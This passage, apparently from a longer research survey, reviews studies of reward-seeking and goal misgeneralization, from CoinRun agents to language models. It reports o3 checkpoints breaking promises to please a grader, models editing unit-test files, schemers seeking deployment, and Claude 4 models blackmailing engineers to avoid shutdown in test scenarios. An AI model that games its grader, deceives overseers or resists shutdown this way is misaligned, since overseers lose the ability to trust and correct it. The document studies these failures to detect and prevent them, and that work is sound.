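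Varied training might encourage reward-seeking. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare reward-seeking with a patchwork of narrower motives, each suited to one kind of task. The patchwork can earn full reward on familiar tasks but may include no suitable motive for a new kind of task. If the model can still tell which actions will score well, training on that task strengthens the general motive to pursue reward. However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a patchwork would be enough, and narrow habits need less reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have scored highest. Reward-seeking is therefore not necessarily the most likely outcome, even though it fits the training rewards perfectly.

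Motives other than pursuing reward fit the training rewards just as well. Mallen and Shlegeris define a schemer as a model that seeks something that would follow from its deployment, such as long-term power, and therefore behaves in whatever way will get it deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes motives close to reward-seeking, and at least comparably plausible, among models that care about the training process. "Reward" is also ambiguous, since a model might aim to pass the tests, to raise the score that the training algorithm uses, or to raise the copy of that score in a log file. These aims lead to the same behaviour until the model gets a chance to edit the log.

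### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training or in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches it in use. A high score alone does not make an agent reward-seeking, so the one-parameter corridor agent does not qualify. Some models do appear to represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing such a representation in Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

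If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change what it does. Amin and Singh's observer learns more about an agent's objective by moving the walls of a maze. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes about its reward. Here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true when it answers questions or acts.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. When GPT-5.5 read that the grader and the user wanted different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that present the claim as fact, and researchers train the model under study to predict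 this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model under study has no behaviour to imitate. Anthropic researchers had also used the method in 2025 to help give a model a hidden objective for others to find.

Teaching a model only what the grader likes is not enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. A model told that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. To prevent such inferences, the documents in the main experiments said that the grader and another authority had opposite preferences. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.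 EU law served as a control, because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code.

The researchers trained two copies of each model. Let f be a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and ¬f the alternative. One copy learned that the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers ¬f, and the second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have feature f, then

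grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The gap can be small even when the effect is strong if nearly all the answers already have the feature, because R cannot exceed 100%. Højmark and colleagues therefore also calculate the gap using the log-odds of each R, log(R/(1 − R)), after smoothing the rates slightly to avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%.

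In a simplified model, the log-odds version measures only the difference between the two authorities' influences. Let b be the log-odds of f without any preferences, and suppose that the grader's preference shifts them by g and the other authority's by d. The two copies then have log-odds of b + g − d and b − g + d, so the gap is 2(g − d). The baseline cancels, and so does any side effect of the documents that is the same in both copies. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities, and also for one that gives them equal weight.

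### The trend across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They took four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages, and measured three stylistic features: double or single quotation marks, two ways of building a list in Python, and two ways of handling errors. With six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference, this required 36 finetuned models for each checkpoint. They tested all of them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

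On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed it. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users against EU law, changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would not produce this pattern. In the simplified model, a larger gap could mean that the grader's influence had grown or that the other authorities' influence had shrunk equally, but either way the grader had more relative weight at the late checkpoint.

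The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises, but the results were mixed on two other sets of tasks that Højmark and colleagues examined closely. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often, but the researchers found that neither these explanations nor several others adequately accounted for the trend. They observed the trend in only one training run.

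### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool to get the access it needed. It could then finish its programming task only by using that tool.

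| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way. The gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

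The 9% figure is less reassuring than it may look, because in that condition the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model was honest when it believed honesty would score well, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. An evaluation that visibly graded honesty would have shown only the good behaviour.

Before the extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. If this effect is equal in both copies, it does not change the gap between their rates, but it makes each rate alone a poor guide to how the original model would behave.

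### Checking the measurement on other models

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained models whose aims they would already know. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and training had moved it towards users, but not far enough to reverse the preference.

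A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The reward depended only on passing unit tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using both ways of building a list and averaging over the three opposing authorities. The gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and more explicitly than Kimi K2.5.

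A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why a model changes how it builds lists when its beliefs about the grader change. The increase is also much larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, though the five sets of training documents overlapped heavily. However, the comparison is partly circular as validation, because it supports the measurement only if the cheating models had become more reward-seeking, which is what the measurement is meant to test.

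A low gap would be harder to interpret than a high one. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks, even when they could answer direct questions about them. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their method extensively before it worked reliably, so on an unfamiliar model a gap near zero might mean only that the documents had not instilled the intended belief. More capable models may also learn to notice that someone has planted a belief.

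### Reward as an end or as a means

These results do not meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser. The late o3 checkpoint sided with its grader, but the experiments did not offer it a choice between its task and control of the reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes closer. A user asked this checkpoint for a random odd number, and it answered 4 because the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers. Across the paper's targeted tests for reward-seeking, which stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39–42% of cases. This is below Turner's threshold of 70%, and giving the answer a grader prefers is not tampering with the grader.

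The experiments also do not show why a model wants the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that developers will deploy it without changing its other aims. In the experiments with opposite beliefs, either kind of model would switch to the style it thought the grader preferred, and either would break the promise if it thought this would score well. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both kinds as reward-seeking. The difference would matter once a grader could no longer affect the model, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

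Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a way to separate some of these motives, called an honest test. Developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward for its own sake should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence should refuse, to avoid revealing itself. Accepting would therefore be informative, but refusing would not, because a model with exactly the aims its developers intended would also refuse.

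## How identical rewards lead to different objectives in new situations

Training on a reward can also produce an agent that pursues a proxy for the thing the designer rewarded, rather than that thing or the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward function.

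Goal misgeneralization can look similar to two other failures, a loss of capability and a wrongly specified reward. In the test corridor, where the coin is on the left, an agent that shuffles between cells 3 and 4 has lost its capability to cross a corridor. An agent that walks straight to the bare right-hand wall still has that capability but goes to the wrong end. This is goal misgeneralization, and the agent scores poorly even by the reward it was trained on. If the designer's program had mistakenly rewarded touching the wall, the same walk would earn full reward despite being unwanted, and the fault would lie in the reward function.

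Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both a loss of capability and a misgeneralized goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed each episode. It earned a positive reward for the next correct sphere and a negative reward for a wrong one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated negative rewards. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

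This agent received its past rewards as an input, but that does not guarantee that an agent will use them. The rewards gave it the information it needed to stop following the bot, much as the recurrent bandit network changes arms after a few failures. However, the bot it followed in training went the right way, so the agent had little reason to learn to check whether the bot was right.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task.

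### The game experiments of 2021 and 2022

The first demonstrations used small networks that played arcade-like games from pixels. These agents were each trained on a single game, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems misgeneralize, but they make the causes easier to isolate.

In CoinRun, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a large variety of layouts, and the agents learned to cope with unfamiliar terrain. But the coin stayed beside the wall in all of these layouts, so the rewards didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agents' failure to go for the coin when it was moved, and higher percentages reduced it further.

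A second game was a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. Agents trained on it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, so the training rewards now favoured going to the cheese. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

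Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents that hoarded keys may have done so because collecting keys gave them more frequent successes than opening chests did. The game shows pictures of the keys an agent has collected in the top right corner of the screen, and some agents spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures.

Shah and colleagues found a similar case in a grid where an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

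Unlike in the training corridor, agents in the games with keys, shields and a wandering piece of cheese could earn different rewards for pursuing the intended objective than for pursuing the proxy. But agents with the wrong objective still scored well enough in training that this difference in reward did little to change them.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, not counting runs where the only way to the gem led through the line. The training reward didn't specify whether the agent should follow colour or shape, so the result is a failure only if the designer wanted it to seek lines.

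### Two objectives from one training run

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which uses the same rewards to train a policy (the actor) and a model that predicts reward (the critic).

To find out what the CoinRun critic had learned, the researchers showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept moving right, although the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. An actor that sought what its critic valued would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it.

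The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned its highest value to the wall and the actor moved right. In training, pursuing any of the three led to the same result, because the coin was beside the wall, touching the coin ended the episode, and no agent ever got past the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. One plausible reason is that they do different jobs. The critic has to predict reward from what is visible, and the wall is a large, easily detected sign that reward is near. The actor has to choose a direction, and moving right nearly always worked.

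The critic has an objective only in a loose sense, which is where an agent that followed its forecasts would go. It never acts. It only forecasts reward, and its forecasts are wrong in levels where the coin is elsewhere. Even so, a designer who examined the critic to learn what the agent was after would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. The experiment also helped to show what the actor was doing. Until then, it was possible that the agent was heading for any tall wall that faced left.

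### Whether the agent represents the coin

An agent that runs past the coin may detect it and ignore it, or may not detect it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline, an agent that only moves or jumps to the right. This agent picked up the coin in 55.50% of test levels, because the coin was often in its way, and their trained agent did so in 59.13%. They think the extra 3.63 points plausibly came entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

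Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It mostly did so after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met a coin halfway. They then trained two policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when the expert should step in. One received the game screen as input, and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal state, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network, and called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. It appeared to be responding to ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at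 all.

The inference is indirect, because a policy trained to earn reward might overlook information that is present but hard to extract. A simpler check would be to train a classifier to tell from the internal state whether a coin is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues' baseline is also evidence against the inference, though it comes from separately trained agents. If Trinh and colleagues are right about their agent, it is misleading to say that it prefers the wall to the coin, because it would be choosing among the features its network had kept, and training had never required it to keep the coin. Its failure would then be closer to a loss of capability, since it might need much further training before it could pursue coins.

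Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACE, collects images from 50 test levels without any rewards and compares them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It then produces two reward functions that fit the training data. In CoinRun, one rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximises the average of the two functions. For the other, a person chooses the correct function by looking at one picture for each, and the agent trains further on that function in the test environment.

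| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right (baseline) | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement over the standard agent, comparing the two agents' margins over the baseline (16.20 and 3.63). The share of coins collected rose by about a fifth. They also describe ACE as using no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the averaging version, but when a person chooses, the choice supplies the one bit of information that the training rewards left out. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce, and the paper tests it only on this game.

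### Changing only the random seed

The agents in the coin and cheese experiments may have learned the wrong objective because the environment made it easy to learn. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) asked how much of the outcome is due to chance. They went back to the maze with the yellow line, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

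They first found that the original comparison was not quite fair, because shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, using the same reward function, network design and training algorithm for all of them. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the sequence of training levels.

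Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents again strongly preferred the gem, although several showed no preference. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others the gem. Most remained competent in both cases. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that uses only the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid detects both the green line and the gem, and tends to choose the line. The agent's apparent preference for colour or shape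 would then depend largely on which grid it happened to use.

An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line on a black background, so if this explanation is right, it should choose both a green line and a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds and found that those with a stronger preference for green lines over red ones tended to prefer the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which supports the explanation but leaves a lot of variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had also learned something about shape.

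They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. Anyone who searches 512 agents for unusual behaviour will find some, and one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. But 1,000 levels per pair is enough to show that the one agent's preference for the white gem was stable. A designer who trained and tested ten agents would almost certainly have missed it.

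An agent's objective can therefore depend partly on chance, so a designer who knows the reward function and the training procedure perfectly may still be unable to predict what the next agent will pursue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one agent's behaviour may not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed, which limits what researchers can learn by studying a single agent in detail.

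### How inductive bias fills the gap

When several objectives fit the rewards equally well, the agent's behaviour in new situations depends on the inductive bias of the network and training method, and on random effects such as the starting parameters. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended objective does, or when the agent achieves the proxy more often than the intended one.

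For example, suppose a very simple agent steps towards whichever side has the greater pull. The coin pulls with strength w_c x_c and the wall with strength w_w x_w, where x_c and x_w measure how visible each object is, and training adjusts the weights w_c and w_w. In training, both objects are always on the right, so the total pull to the right is w_c x_c + w_w x_w. This total changes with each weight at a rate equal to that object's visibility, so each policy-gradient update moves the weights along the direction (x_c, x_w).

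If the weights start at (a, b), training takes them to (a + x_c t, b + x_w t), where t grows as the agent learns. Now put the coin on the left and leave the wall on the right. The wall's pull exceeds the coin's by

x_w b − x_c a + (x_w² − x_c²)t.

Suppose the wall is three times as visible as the coin, so that x_c = 1 and x_w = 3, and both weights start at zero. The wall then pulls with strength 9t and the coin with strength t, so the agent walks to the wall. The reward did not favour the wall, but the wall took up more of the screen, so each update changed its weight more, and its visibility counts again when the agent chooses where to go.

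If the coin and the wall are equally visible, with x_c = x_w = 1, the term with t is zero and the difference is b − a. The starting weights alone then determine which way the agent goes, and more training on the same levels can't change that. A yellow line on a black background is a roughly similar case, since the line is equally bright in the red and green grids. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their agents a red line and a green line, the preferences split about evenly.

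When a level breaks the pattern by putting the coin on the left and the wall on the right, stepping towards the coin moves the weights along (x_c, −x_w), which strengthens the coin's influence and weakens the wall's. The 2% of CoinRun levels with a moved coin supplied this kind of information.

Real networks also learn which features to detect, so nobody can calculate their biases from a formula like this one. Even similar tasks can produce opposite biases. The agents that Brown and Young trained in small mazes usually relied on shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent relied on colour. Without inductive bias, an agent would have no basis for acting sensibly in a level it had never seen, but a bias that helps it cross unfamiliar terrain may also lead it to the wrong goal.

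### Language models and what they learned earlier

Language models can misgeneralize without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, ten example dialogues in which the task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The examples were consistent both with asking for whatever is unknown and with always asking something before answering.

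What a language model has already learned from text also influences what it learns from ambiguous examples when it is later trained on how to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents about the values each was supposed to have. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences without giving reasons.

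The first copy then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had weaker effects than training on both the documents and the cheese conversations, so the conversations mattered too. The copies were trained to imitate examples, without rewards, but as in the model of coin and wall, identical data led to different objectives because the parameters started at different values. The researchers chose those starting values deliberately, whereas a random seed set them in the colour experiment.

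Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The model acts as a company's email assistant, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. Training on documents about the model's intended principles, then on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more of that training, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may help less as training increases.

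### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. One kind of data closely copied the test scenarios but showed the assistant behaving well.

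| Additional training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Close copies of the test, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

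Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had little effect. One explanation is that these examples, like the training corridor, fit too many objectives. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may be honest, cautious or busy with another task. Examples that include reasons rule out more of these objectives. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet this data worked as well as the larger set of scenarios with about 1/28 of the text.

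A good score on the test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, but the model trained on advice did better in them. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

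Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were aimed at the test. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

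Most of these experiments used imitation, but one varied the situations in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's harmlessness training had consisted mainly of chats in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers kept the requests, but added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the instructions more varied. Models trained with these changes improved faster on the misalignment tests, though the effect was small. The changes probably made it harder for a model to learn to behave well only in plain chats, much as moving the coin makes it harder to learn only to move right.

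It is unclear how effective such methods can be. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could limit the damage when a model does learn to cheat. Such a model may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The study trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with being well aligned, and used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems to teach it to cheat. The problems had incorrect tests, which the model could pass by writing the expected outputs into its code or avoid by ending the program before they ran. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment.

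In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Part of his team's work is now to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

### When every reward is correct

The examples so far all involve new situations, but *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports unwanted behaviour on test problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems, even though the researchers made no mistakes in what they reinforced. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded those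 answers and trained the model on the honest ones, but removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts. The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer. In half of the honest answers, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. Training a model to imitate only honest answers resembles giving each of them a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Like a REINFORCE update, this makes every part of a rewarded response more likely, including the reasoning. The model therefore learned to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to, and sometimes acted on the thought. This fits Turner's view that reward reinforces the computations behind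 an action. But the researchers did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the obvious way to confirm the cause.

The effect depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same honest answers, but still more than copies trained with the instruction left in. The researchers tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today.

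They point out that their experiment is not a case of goal misgeneralization in the usual sense, because the training problems were not ambiguous about the test problems. The ambiguity was in the reasoning, since correct rewards for outcomes do not constrain the reasoning that produces them.

A designer can also benefit from changing the prompt. Azarbal describes recontextualization, which generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then reinforces them under prompts that tolerate it. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt tolerates misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits to Wichers and colleagues and to Tan and colleagues, starts from rewards known to be faulty. During training, the prompt explicitly permits the cheating that those rewards encourage. The model then associates cheating with having permission,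 and should be less likely to cheat without it. The designer changes only the prompt and leaves the faulty rewards as they were.

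## Choosing training situations that separate rival objectives

When several objectives fit everything an agent has done or been rewarded for, more data of the same kind will not separate them. Situations in which each objective would lead to a different action can help, such as the 2% of CoinRun levels with a moved coin. An observer can use such situations to find out which objective an agent has, and a trainer can use them to influence which one it learns. Both have to find these situations without knowing all the rival objectives in advance.

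### An experimenter with full control

Amin and Singh asked how much an observer could learn with complete control over an environment's dynamics. Their experimenter has a fixed set of d states and decides where each action leads from each state, and with what probability. The agent reveals its whole optimal policy for that environment, and the experimenter then designs the next one. The procedure needs only two actions and has two stages:

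1. The experimenter finds the best and worst states. In each experiment, the states are in pairs. One action keeps the agent where it is, and the other moves it to the partner state. An agent that stays in s instead of moving to s′ shows that R(s) ≥ R(s′). One experiment can test d/2 pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and about log₂ d experiments find it. The worst state takes about as many.
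2. The experimenter places every other state on a scale between these two. The agent can now never leave the best or worst state once it arrives. In every other state s, one action keeps the agent in s, and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, R(s) is at most αR_min + (1 − α)R_max. If it stays, R(s) is at least that much. The experimenter then adjusts α and repeats the test.

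If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. Suppose an agent values the bare wall at 0.3. It takes a gamble worth 0.5, refuses one worth 0.25 and takes one worth 0.375, so after three experiments its value for the wall is known to lie between 0.25 and 0.375. Each experiment halves the interval for every state at once, so the procedure needs O(log(d/ε)) experiments to find every reward to within ε. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, that is about 20 experiments.

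This removes all experimental ambiguity, but only for an agent that the experimenter knows to be optimal and whose reward is not constant.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) instead let the experimenter add a known reward to the agent's own. In each state, the agent can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The experimenter adds a positive or negative reward for staying and observes whether the agent stays. Repeating this with different amounts determines every state's reward to within ε in O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are, because the experimenter no longer has to search for the best and worst states. The added rewards also reveal the scale of the agent's reward, which can't be inferred from its behaviour under its own reward alone.

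They also consider a helper that cannot choose its tasks. The helper proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. If every task is the same, the helper may never identify the person's reward function, but it can copy the person after one demonstration. More generally, the helper keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out about half the region, and the helper needs at most O(d² log(d/ε)) corrections, even if an adversary picks the tasks. A helper can therefore learn to act well without learning the objective, as long as someone corrects its mistakes in new situations.

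### Choosing among the environments available

An experimenter can often choose only from a limited set of environments. A psychologist, for example, can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make a step left lead to the far corner. For this setting, Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the set of reward functions that still fit the agent's behaviour. Their greedy algorithm calculates, for each environment, the smallest reduction in volume that any response from the agent could produce, then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest. Each experiment can only remove reward functions that earlier ones have left, and these diminishing returns make the greedy choice nearly as good as planning ahead. If the initial volume is at most V, n ln(V/ε) greedy experiments come within ε of the best reduction that any strategy could guarantee with n experiments.

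They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 at best. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information about the rewards.

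Reducing volume can waste experiments on differences that would never affect anyone's decisions. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment T that solves

maximise over T the minimum, over all policies π, of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here V(π, R, T) is the expected return of policy π in environment T under the reward function R, V* is the highest possible return, and E averages over the observer's current beliefs about R. The observer looks for the environment where even the best single policy would lose the most return on average across the candidate reward functions. Suppose the observer thinks the corridor agent's objective is equally likely to be the coin or the wall. The training level scores 0, because stepping right is best under both objectives. The test level scores 0.45, because whichever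 way a helper goes, it has a 50% chance of losing 0.9. The observer should therefore watch the agent in the test level.

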